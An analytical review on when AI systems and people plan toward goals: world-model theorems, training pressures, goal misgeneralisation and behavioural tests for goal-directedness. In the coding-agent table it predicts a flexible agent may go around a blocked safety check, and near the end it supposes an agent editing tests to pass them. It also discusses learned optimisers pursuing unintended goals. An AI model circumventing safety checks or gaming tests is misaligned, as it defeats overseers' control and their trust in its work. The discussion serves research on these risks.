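Some language models choose like people because researchers trained them to. Binz, Akata and colleagues created Centaur in 2025 by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur learned to predict each person's next choice from a written record of the experiment so far.

Centaur predicts people's choices in the two-step task well. Researchers measure this with the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options gives 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51 on a version of the task with magic carpets, compared with 0.61 for a standard model that combines planning and model-free learning. When Centaur generated the choices, its simulated players ranged from mostly model-free to mostly model-based,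 much as people do.

Successful imitation should produce that range. If many people in the training data switch after a reward that followed a rare transition, a model can learn to predict the switch whether or not it works out the consequences. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to assume that a system works like a person because it gives the same answers.

To support this argument, they gave five general-purpose language models a document about the rewards in the task and compared their choices with a person's. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), close to Centaur, though they had not been trained on human choices as Centaur was. But the document included information about the reward on the current trial, which a person does not have when choosing. When the researchers removed that information and retested two models, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669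 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that other models can match Centaur in a fair test, but the argument that matching a person's choices does not reveal the mechanism behind them does not depend on it.

Da Pelo and colleagues also argued that Centaur lacks two processes people are thought to use in the task. In their view, it does not learn gradually from feedback, because its weights stay fixed during a game, and it does not perform model-based evaluation, because it has no explicit mechanism for combining transition probabilities with values. Neither reason is conclusive. Wang and colleagues' networks learned new tasks with fixed weights, and the Sokoban networks learned to plan without a built-in planning mechanism. Researchers would have to examine and alter Centaur's internal activity to find out how it makes its predictions.

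Language models can suggest new explanations of human behaviour. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of different strategies inside language models that were simulating people's decisions, including in the two-step task. The researchers used what they found to revise standard models of human choice, and the revised models better predicted choices they had not been fitted to. The support for these revisions comes from the human choices, so the revisions could be right about people even if the language models work completely differently.

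## Must an agent that can reach many goals have a model of the world?

An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain accurate information about what its actions lead to. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved this for a simple class of environments in *General agents need world models*, and showed how an observer can extract the information from the agent's choices alone. The result holds regardless of the agent's training or internal workings, so it cannot show whether the agent predicts consequences when it acts.

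### The theorem

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always knows its current state. The probability of moving to any given next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent can also eventually get from any state to any other. Sokoban does not meet this last condition because some pushes can't be undone.

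A goal is a series of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Depending on the subgoal, the agent must achieve it immediately, at the next step, or at any later time. A goal can allow alternatives, such as cleaning two rooms in either order. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative.

The agent is a policy $\pi$ that receives a goal $\psi$ and chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far, with no randomness. It need not be perfect. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, it must satisfy

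$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi,\psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi',\psi).$$

The maximum is the best chance of success any policy could have, and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of it. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. The theorem states that an observer can use the policy to calculate an estimate $\hat p$ whose error is at most

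$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.2, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Agent falls short by up to 10% | By up to 50% | By up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 401 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Deeper goals reduce the error considerably. Competence matters less until the agent becomes very unreliable.

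### Reading the model from the agent's choices

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 20% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the robot two goals and lets it pursue either one:

- Turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times.
- Turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The turn only serves to show which goal the robot has picked. The robot has no deadline and can always get back to the door, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens:

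| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | right |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | left |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | left |

The observer raises $k$ one step at a time and finds that a perfect robot switches from right to left at 2. Dividing 2 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.2. If the door opened half the time, the switch would come at 5.

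An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point. If it turned left when $k$ was 1, its chance of success would be 38% instead of 62%, which is about 40% short of the best possible chance. A robot that must stay within 10% of the best cannot make this mistake, but if the robot may fall short by 50%, it can, and the observer would then estimate the probability as 0.1. More pushes give a finer scale and a better estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. Ten pushes require a depth of 21, because the robot has to turn once and then, for each push, reach the door and get the right result.

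By repeating this procedure for every combination of state, action and result, the observer can recover the whole set of transition probabilities.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

An agent needs much less information if its goals concern only the next step. Suppose the robot has one move to get through either of two doors. A cached preference for the door more likely to open would be enough, because the robot would make the same choice whether the chances were 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%.

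Richens and colleagues proved that an observer cannot infer any limits on a single transition probability, even from a perfect one-step policy. Whatever the agent chooses would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, and there the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

### A test with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents moved at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, built a model from their observations, and planned with it. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices.

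With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those with 10,000. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Increasing the depth to 600 hardly reduced them further, presumably because the agents' models were inaccurate.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked because they did well on average, which is encouraging, since real agents are also likely to perform unevenly across goals. However, the researchers had built these agents with a model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but not that an agent trained only by reward would acquire one.

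### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension holds only if the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by less than half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the observer's two goals would always achieve at least half the best possible chance, yet the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. With 50 pushes of the sticky door and an agent that falls short by up to 10%, the largest possible error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10.

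For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes found that simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer a choice between the door opening several times in a row and staying shut several times in a row. The sticky door has a 20% chance of opening once, a 21% chance of staying shut seven times in a row, and a 17% chance of staying shut eight times. A perfect robot would therefore choose seven failures over one opening, but one opening over eight failures. From those two choices, the observer can work out that the door's chance of opening is between about 18.8% and 20.3%.

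Cifuentes also proved that the theorem holds when the agent cannot fully observe its state. Surprisingly, this includes environments where every state looks the same. A robot that sees nothing can still wander at random until it pushes the door, and with no deadline this works as well as any other method. Its only real decision is the first turn, and to make it, the robot needs to know how often the door opens.

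The result depends on how the goals are defined. They refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less. It would also fail in some environments if the goals referred only to what the agent observes. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly on such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

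Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studied agents that bet on their future observations, assuming only that they do well on average. Good performance does not generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. But it does require the agent's memory to keep some histories distinct. If two histories call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that remembers them as the same will do badly after at least one of them. So what an agent has to represent depends on which predictions its tasks test.

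### How many goals must the agent master?

Reaching every goal up to a given depth is demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers imperfect agents that always take the same action given the same state and goal. It proves that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, no such agent can keep its chance of success above a fixed fraction of the best possible. Small failures can build up over many subgoals. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best to achieve each of 100 independent subgoals is only 37% as likely to achieve all of them.

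This does not contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth. The theorem's proof also uses only a small set of goals for each transition. Lu and colleagues therefore check transitions one at a time, so an agent can pass on some while knowing little about others. They tested this in a simulated maze with 625 positions. The agent took nearly the best route to a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

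The check requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it is more useful for auditing an agent in a simulator than for learning about an unknown environment. An agent that fails the check may still have a good model but plan badly with it. Collins and Cockburn made the same point about people who fail tests of goal-directed behaviour.

### Containing a model without consulting it

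In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tries to make precise the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like machinery inside. The theorem by Richens and colleagues only partly answers this question. They acknowledge that it proves the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that language agents need world models and cites the theorem as proof. It also cites the theorem to support the idea that an agent does no worse if it can predict feedback before acting. That idea may well be true, but the theorem does not establish that capable agents make such predictions.

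An agent could pass the observer's test with a table of stored answers. The environment in the experiment has 20 states, five actions and 20 possible next states, giving 2,000 transitions to estimate. With 50 attempts at each, the proof's procedure requires about 100,000 choices between two goals. An agent could store the right choice for each, plus 400 entries that give the best move from every state towards every other. It would then be perfect at every goal the procedure uses. The observer could extract an accurate model by comparing the agent's answers to different goals, even though the agent itself only looks up its next move.

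The 100,000 answers would take up only about 12.5 kilobytes. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, explains that an observer can rule out a lookup table if a program gives more correct answers than a table the size of the program could hold. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no realistic agent could store an answer for each one. But the recovery procedure tests too few goals to rule out a table, and even an agent without a table might rely on stored routes instead of planning.

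The table also stores more than it needs to. For each transition, the 50 answers switch only once, so the agent could store just the 2,000 switching points, which are nearly the transition probabilities themselves. Pressure towards simplicity might therefore push a network towards something more like a separate model. This is an inference from the procedure, and no experiment has tested it.

Transition revaluation would help distinguish these agents. Suppose someone oils the sticky door, and the robot discovers this by pushing it a few times. A planner that updates its model can immediately change its choice for every goal that involves the door, while an agent with a table would have to correct each stored answer separately. We can't use the theorem to predict which will happen, because it assumes that transition probabilities never change.

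### When someone else supplies the goal

The agent in the theorem receives its goal as an input, much as the delivery robot receives a room number. An observer could ask the robot to make thousands of different deliveries and learn from its choices how every door and corridor behaves. The observer would not learn what the robot would do without a request, or whether it would resist a change to the request. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could use the recovered model to check whether a plan is safe, but the model describes only the building and not the robot's goals.

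A robot that succeeds at the requested goals may still have a goal of its own. If it ignored requests in order to pursue that goal, it would not be competent enough to meet the theorem's assumption. But many of the subgoals have no deadline, so the robot could spend a month on its own project between two pushes of the door and still count as perfectly competent. Adding deadlines would penalize such detours, though Cifuentes's warning about time penalties suggests that the theorem might then need a different proof.

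An agent can also plan for a goal of its own without meeting the theorem's conditions. The Sokoban network plans, but it has only had one kind of goal, so an observer cannot offer it a choice between two. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much the best policy for a single fixed reward reveals about the environment. With 20 states, five actions and no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, the policy reveals about 46 bits, the information needed to pick one of five actions in each state. Specifying the probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits. An agent with a single goal could therefore plan with a detailed model that its behaviour barely reveals.

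## Which training pressures should make an AI pursue goals explicitly?

Training should make an agent pursue goals explicitly when predicting consequences earns clearly more reward than relying on stored responses. Evidence from people and trained networks suggests four conditions that should create this advantage and two that should reduce it. All six are inferences, because the experiments on people did not train networks and the experiments on networks rarely changed one condition at a time.

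### Goals that change between episodes

An agent that receives a different goal in each episode cannot get much reward by repeating one routine. People cope well with such changes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, asked 24 people to make two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token. Each colour's cash value changed on every trial, and people saw the new values before choosing. The participants' choices ruled out a purely model-free strategy.

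When goals change, a network has to take the current goal into account to earn its reward, so it should learn to represent that goal. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues built an agent with a default network and a control network. Their earlier paper on it, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), reported that only the control network represented the current goal.

Storing a response for every goal also takes more memory as the number of goals grows. A delivery robot that always goes to the same room in a 100-room building needs 99 stored directions, one for each of the other rooms. With 100 possible destinations, it needs 9,900. If each request can also forbid any combination of 20 corridors, there are more than a million combinations for every destination. One map of which rooms connect would be enough for all of them. A network with only a few goals may therefore store a response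 to each, but one with many goals, or goals made of several parts, should learn to plan.

Researchers could test this by giving two identical networks the same amount of practice, one on a few goals and the other on many, and then testing both on a new goal. The prediction would be wrong if the network trained on many goals had to learn the new one from scratch.

### Action effects that change faster than the weights

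Training changes a network's weights a little at a time. If a corridor closes for an hour and the weights take weeks to adjust, a route stored in the weights can't account for the closure. The network has to keep track of the closure in its internal activity and work out a route from there. Changes too fast for the weights to follow should favour planning.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* similarly suggests that planning stayed dominant in one experiment because the mazes kept changing, so cached values may never have become reliable enough to take over.

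The agent must be able to learn about the changes. Kim and colleagues also varied how predictable the first choice was and how many options people had at the second. In some conditions the first choice led to the expected place 90% of the time, and in others it led to either of two places equally often. People tended to plan more when they had four options instead of two, although the researchers had expected the extra options to overwhelm them. But when the result of the first choice was also unpredictable, people fell back on model-free choice. Pure randomness should likewise do little to favour planning in a network, because prediction cannot improve the choice.

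Trained networks give only indirect evidence. The networks that learned the two-step task faced just two hidden situations and probably stored a rule for each, so the prediction should hold only when there are too many possible changes to store a rule for each. A good test would train one network in buildings where corridors open and close and another in a fixed building, then close a combination of corridors that neither network had seen closed together. If the first network found a detour no sooner than the second, the prediction would fail.

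### Long tasks with irreversible mistakes

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an agent makes a mistake on 5% of them. If it can retry a failed step, it needs only about one extra step on average. But if any mistake ruins the task, it succeeds 36% of the time. Looking ahead could then be very valuable, because cutting the error rate to 1% would raise the success rate to 82%.

People plan more when mistakes lead to larger losses. In He and colleagues' spider game, players clicked more often when a wrong path could lose them 1,000 points. The experiment varied the size of the loss but not whether players could recover from it, so it supports only part of the prediction.

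The Sokoban networks fit the prediction too, but a network can also avoid fatal mistakes with simple rules, such as never pushing a box into a corner with no target. Rules work when dangerous moves look alike. Planning helps more when whether a move is safe depends on what the agent needs to do much later. But long tasks make planning harder to learn, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of many steps was wrong.

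To test whether Sokoban favours planning because its mistakes can be irreversible, researchers could train networks on a version in which the agent can pull boxes as well as push them. If these networks formed plans as early as networks trained on the standard game, and relied on them as much, irreversibility would not be the reason.

### Thinking that costs little compared with its benefit

As the review *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* also notes, people tend to plan when the gain is worth the cost. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, derived a similar condition for trained agents. They treat thinking as an action that changes only the agent's internal state. It earns no reward and does not affect the outside world. Training by model-free improvement can make an agent start thinking in state $s$ only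 if, for every outside action $a$,

$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>q(s,\tau,a).$$

Thinking changes the agent's internal state from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. The left side is the reward the agent can expect after thinking, discounted by $\gamma$ for the delay. The right side is the reward it can expect if it acts now. Suppose acting now brings 8 points and thinking first brings 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, thinking is worth 9 points, so training favours it. With $\gamma=0.7$, thinking is worth only 7 points, so the agent should act now.

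The condition also requires that thinking lead the agent to better actions than it would otherwise take. Hanna and Corrado showed this with a network that moved around a five-by-five grid. Before any training by reward, the network learned to walk to the lower right corner after the letter A and to the upper left corner after the letter B. It was then rewarded for visiting both corners in order, and it learned to do this much faster when it could produce the letters itself. A successful network produced an A, walked to the first corner, produced a B and walked to the second. Networks without the earlier training did not learn the task.

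Those letters triggered two stored skills, and the agent did not have to predict where either would lead. Thinking that takes little effort should therefore lead to explicit goal pursuit only when it includes predictions.

Hanna and Corrado also tested whether language models meet their condition. One model's accuracy at adding five numbers rose from 5% to 96% when they put the correct partial sums in the prompt, which left only the last addition to the model. This shows that good intermediate results help, but not that the model would have written them itself.

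To test the prediction, researchers could train copies of a language model on tasks that require looking ahead, penalizing written reasoning by a different amount for each copy. The prediction would fail if the copies with the smallest penalties adapted no better to a new goal than the others.

### Long practice on a stable set of tasks

The same inequality explains why practice could make an agent stop thinking. If practice raises the value of acting immediately from 8 points to 9.5, and thinking first is still worth 9, the agent should act immediately. Hanna and Corrado simulated this in a corridor with ten positions. The agent first learned to think and then follow a good stored policy. After four rounds of improvement it no longer thought when near the goal, and after ten it did not think at all. They also proved that, in their framework, an optimal agent that can store the best action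 for every situation never thinks, because thinking only delays the reward.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a fixed set of tools, one by imitating examples and the other by reward. As training went on, both copies became less likely to try something else when a tool returned nothing. This resembles the mice that, after long training, kept pressing for a drink they no longer wanted.

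In some tests, however, most of the damage came early in training. When a tool's reply told the model to use a different tool, the original model's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower than with unchanged tools. After 200 steps of imitation training the gap was 48.2 points, and after 800 steps it was 45.3. Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to have mattered more here than training for a long time.

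Practice should also do less to replace planning when the tasks are too varied for the agent to memorize. The Sokoban network still benefited from extra thinking time on hard levels late in training. The prediction that practice replaces planning therefore applies to a small, stable set of tasks. To test it, researchers could keep training an agent on such a set long after its reward had stopped rising, and periodically lower the value of a familiar outcome. If the agent's choices changed just as quickly at the end of training as at the beginning, the prediction would be wrong.

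### Pressure to stay close to a simple default policy

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* analyses agents that receive a penalty for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy in a single choice is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose action A is worth one point more than action B, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the default probability of each action is 50%, the agent picks A 73% of the time. If the default probability of A is 10%, the agent picks A 23% of the time, even though A is worth more to it.

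Overriding a default also seems to take people effort. In the Stroop task, they have to name the colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, although they are more practised at reading the word. When people can choose between two versions of the task, they tend to choose the one with fewer such conflicts. Moskovitz and colleagues found the same preference in their agent. Its default network had learned to read the word and ignore the instruction, so the agent incurred a penalty when it followed an instruction to name the colour.

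A default that ignores the goal should thus make an agent less responsive to unusual goals. But Moskovitz and colleagues also found that, after training to reach several places in a grid, the agent found the shortest paths to new destinations in fewer trials than an agent trained without the pressure. The default may have stored ways of moving around that were useful for any destination. Similarly, *Linear reinforcement learning* shows that an agent can replan for new goals if its default treats all actions alike.

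Whether a pull towards default behaviour suppresses planning depends on what the default contains. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself during reward training. If that version already reasons about consequences, the penalty may protect planning. The prediction that the pull suppresses planning applies to simple defaults that leave out the goal. It would be wrong if a stronger pull towards such a default did not slow an agent's response to a changed goal.

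### What two coding agents should do

Suppose developers give two copies of the same language model equal amounts of reward training on coding jobs. One copy always follows the same workflow in the same codebase. It updates a software library, runs the tests with one command and submits the change. The other copy handles varied requests in codebases that people keep editing while it works.

Taken together, the predictions suggest that the two should react differently when something changes:

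| Change | Agent trained on one workflow | Agent trained on varied work |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a report on the update's risks, with no edits | tends to make the update anyway | investigates and writes the report |
| The test command has a new name, given in the instructions | tends to repeat the old command | reads the instructions and uses the new one |
| The tests must now run before the update | tends to keep the old order | works out the new order |
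| A safety check blocks the usual way of submitting | tends to get stuck | looks for another way, which may include going around the check |

How soon an agent adapts matters as well as whether it succeeds, because an agent that relearns through failed attempts may eventually reach the same result as one that changes its plan immediately. For this reason, *AgentChangeBench* (2025), which changes the user's goal during banking, shopping and airline conversations, measures recovery separately from success.

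The experiments by Lv and colleagues come close to testing the agent with one workflow. When a tool's reply redirected the model to another tool, the reward-trained copy switched tools, while the imitation-trained copy often carried on as if the first call had worked. The reward-trained copy also adapted when a tool began multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and it used a new tool that combined several familiar steps. But both copies did badly when they had to use the tools in reverse order, even though the instructions stated the new order. The reward-trained copy was more flexible than the table suggests, possibly because the original language model already had some of this flexibility.

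Varied examples helped the copy trained by imitation. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of its examples, for instance by rewriting the tools' names or adding unexpected replies. After 800 steps, reversing the order of the tools lowered its accuracy by 9.8 points instead of 28.0. Rewriting names and descriptions accounted for most of this improvement, perhaps because the model then had to read the descriptions. The drop after a redirection also shrank, from 45.3 points to 5.3. However, the altered examples included similar redirections, so the model may only have learned a rule for handling them.

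Broadly capable agents still struggle when something changes during a job. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped 17 coding agents partway through their work and had each continue twice from the same point, once normally and once after a relevant change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the normal continuations but only 25% of the changed ones. No agent earned any credit for handling changes to the rules of a tool or session. The agents did much better with some other changes. For example, Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% when a user had edited the code.

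To pass, an agent also had to preserve other people's valid work and check the current state of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol once passed all 39 original tests but failed because it had removed a colleague's addition. So failing this benchmark does not necessarily mean that an agent was acting from habit.

Allowing more computation, by raising the limit from 4 million to 16 million tokens, improved the score by less than 0.3 percentage points in five of the systems. Telling the agent about the change, showing it the current state and deleting the conversation from before the change raised scores by 6 to 9 points. Deleting the conversation helped most in four of the five systems. An agent's record of its earlier work may keep it on an outdated course much as a habit would, even though the record is only a few hours old and has not changed the agent's weights.

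### Two other accounts of how planning arises

AI safety researchers had asked a similar question several years before Bush and colleagues found plans inside a Sokoban network. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered when training would produce a learned optimiser, a system that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on some objective. They illustrated the effect of variety with a simple formula. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, and the agent will face $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Giving the agent the ability to do $x$ bits of search when it acts uses up $f(x)$ of the training. The total available for each situation is

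$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $20x$. With 10 situations the total is $100-x$, so searching makes the agent worse. With 100 situations it is $10+0.8x$, so the agent should search as much as it can. Searching helps when there are more than 20 situations. Real situations have more in common than the formula assumes, so rules of thumb are more useful than it suggests.

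This argument supports the predictions about changing goals and changing action effects, since both increase the number of situations a system faces. Hubinger and colleagues also expected narrow tasks and penalties for computing time to discourage search, and memory to encourage it. They added that predicting human behaviour might give a system planning machinery it could reuse. This possibility matters for language models, which learn from human writing.

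The two lists seem to differ on simplicity because its effect depends on which part of the agent has to be simple. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a preference for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A planner can therefore be the shortest solution when the whole agent must be compact and handle many goals. Moskovitz and colleagues found that simplicity produced a default that ignored the goal. The default can leave the goal out when only the default must be compact and another network can correct it.

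Seth Herd describes steering subsystems, the parts of a mind or machine that direct it towards outcomes. His account starts with the critic, which estimates future reward. A critic may only help to train an agent's responses, which in people produces habits, or it may evaluate predicted outcomes while the agent is choosing, as when a chess program looks ahead. In the most flexible kind of steering, the system represents a particular goal, such as buying a snack, and uses it to make a plan and set subgoals. This last kind clearly fits the definition of an explicitly goal-directed agent.

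On Herd's account, developers can also make an AI pursue goals explicitly without relying on training pressure. For example, they can write a program that gives a language model a goal, asks it for a plan and then has it carry out each step. Such a system may represent its goal explicitly even if none of the four favourable conditions held during training. A goal written in plain language may also be easier to inspect and correct than one learned in training and stored in the weights.

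### How people and networks differ

Planning is effortful for people because they get tired and can hold only a few things in mind. Networks don't tire, and the time and electricity their reasoning uses affect training only if developers limit the reasoning, penalise it or discount delayed rewards. Developers therefore partly decide how strongly training favours reasoning that uses little time and computation.

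A single pass through a standard network also takes the same amount of computation whether the network looks up an answer or plans. This weakens the prediction about long practice. A rat can save effort by replacing planning with habit, but the same change does not reduce computation within a network's single pass, so training may leave its planning in place, but different computations still have to share the network's weights and layers. The prediction should hold better for written reasoning, where each extra token requires another pass.

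Neural networks can get far more practice than people. The best-known Sokoban network trained for a billion steps, which would take a person about 32 years at one move per second without breaks. With that much practice, a network can store responses to situations that a person would have to work out, but it can also develop planning methods that a person would never have time to discover. Long training alone therefore does not predict whether a network will learn stored responses or planning methods.

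Theories of arbitration usually assume that the brain already has a planner and a store of values, and describe which should control a choice. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, does not start with these two systems to choose between. It may build a mixture of them, or something like a successor representation. It may also fail to reach a good planner if half-built versions earn no extra reward, which Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of reachability. A network that has learned to predict human text may begin much closer to a working planner than a randomly initialised one, so the same training pressure could affect the two differently.

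Because of these differences, some of the human evidence is more useful than the rest. Arguments about when prediction leads to better choices should also apply to AI, because they depend on the task, but arguments about mental effort apply only where training imposes a similar penalty.

### Why these pressures do not determine the goal

Even if training makes an agent pursue a goal explicitly, the goal may not be the one developers intended. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both would earn the same reward. In a building with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things might plan an excellent route to a red object that isn't a door. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation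 but pursues an unintended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that agents trained on randomly generated games can learn to pursue something that usually accompanies the reward instead of the reward itself. More varied training reduced the problem when it helped the agents distinguish the two. Variety can therefore encourage explicit goals and also help to pick out the right one, but only if it separates the reward from the things that usually accompany it. For example, training on a million different mazes in which the goal is always a red door would encourage an agent to plan, but wouldn't teach it whether to seek doors or red things.

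Earlier training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most then trained on a second object. The researchers placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A score for each object, estimated from other pairs, predicted the more popular object in a pair about 90% of the time.

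Those preferences depended on more than the latest reward. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change what the agent preferred. The experiments show that reward can leave an agent with consistent preferences that its developers did not choose, but they don't show whether these agents planned.

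Better planning can make things worse if an agent has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate model of the world could help such an agent pursue that goal more competently. Penalising the time an agent spends thinking might not help either. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a time penalty may favour a substitute goal that is easier to compute, just as people evolved to want food without having to work out how eating affects the number of descendants they have.

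The choice of training situations can reduce the risk. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ordinary training on random grid worlds with methods that select situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent with a substitute goal does especially badly where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so these methods tend to select those situations. Agents trained this way were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than those trained ordinarily, although the methods did not always find the best policy.

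The coding agent trained on varied work has the same problem. If it earns a reward whenever the tests pass, it may learn to aim for working software or for passing tests. Training on thousands of different codebases will not distinguish between these goals if good software passes its tests in all of them. An agent that plans how to pass tests might later edit a test because that is easier than fixing the program. To discourage this, developers would need to include jobs where the tests are wrong or easy to change, and base the reward on whether the software works.

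## How can goal-directedness be detected in a trained AI?

Researchers can test for goal-directedness in a trained AI by changing the task and checking whether its choices change as a planner's would. They need several such tests because no single change distinguishes a planner from every agent that resembles one. To learn how the network makes its choices, they also need to look inside it.

### Four tests and five kinds of agent

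Researchers may need to tell a planner apart from a successor agent, a cached-value agent, and two simpler kinds of agent. A stimulus-response agent repeats whatever it has done most often in a situation. A cue-based imitator, such as the reward-as-cue agent, has learned a response to each signal.

Four tests can help detect goal-directedness: reward revaluation, extra thinking time, transition revaluation, and transition reversal. The last two change where the agent's choices lead. In transition revaluation, the agent discovers the change partway along a route and then has to choose again from the start. In transition reversal, it sees the new results each time it makes its first choice.

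| Agent | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Reversed transitions | Extra thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | keeps its old choice | keeps its old choice | keeps its old choice | no benefit |
| Cached value | keeps its old choice | keeps its old choice | relearns slowly from reward | no benefit |
| Successor representation | switches | keeps its old choice | switches after seeing the new results a few times | no benefit, unless it replays past experience |
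| Cue-based imitator | switches only if it has practised such changes | switches only if it has practised such changes | follows its old rule and chooses wrongly | no benefit |
| Planner | switches | switches | switches after seeing the new results a few times | may choose better |

Simulations by Russek and colleagues and by Akam and colleagues support many of the entries in the first three columns. The rest are inferences from how each agent works.

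Reward revaluation distinguishes agents that consider an outcome's current value from those that only repeat or look up a response. A successor agent passes this test as easily as a planner does, but transition revaluation can distinguish them. Reversing the transitions is most useful for detecting the imitator, whose rules work only if each first choice still leads to the same place as before.

In transition revaluation, a successor agent that replays its experiences can correct its table during a pause. Researchers should therefore test the agent immediately and again after a delay. If it fails at first but later succeeds without any new experience, it has probably used replay.

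Better performance with extra time suggests that the agent was still working something out, as the Sokoban networks seem to have been. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence against planning, because a planner gains nothing from waiting if the problem is easy or it has already finished planning.

### Controls from experiments on animals and people

A network with memory can learn through its internal activity during a test, even when its weights are frozen. Researchers should therefore withhold the results of the agent's choices, as psychologists withhold food, or count only its first choice after the change.

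Researchers also need a control in which they change something that should not affect the behaviour, as Adams and Dickinson did by making some rats averse to a food they had not worked for. With a language model, the control could be an announcement, in similar words, that an unrelated outcome has lost its value. If the model changes its behaviour as much as it does when the relevant outcome loses value, it may be reacting to the announcement itself.

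Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, used controls of this kind. Language models chose one of six responses after Jia changed either a decisive piece of information or an irrelevant cue. The score was

$$B=P(\text{correct action}\mid\text{decisive change})-P(\text{changed action}\mid\text{irrelevant cue}).$$

An agent that responds correctly to 90% of decisive changes but also changes its action after 40% of irrelevant cues would score 0.5.

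In an experiment by Jia, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max always chose correctly when they saw only the decisive information. When Jia replaced it with the same kind of information from a different case, they were right less than 2% of the time. But the decisive information included the code for the correct action, so the models could have copied it. The results show that the models' actions depended on the right information, but not that the models predicted consequences.

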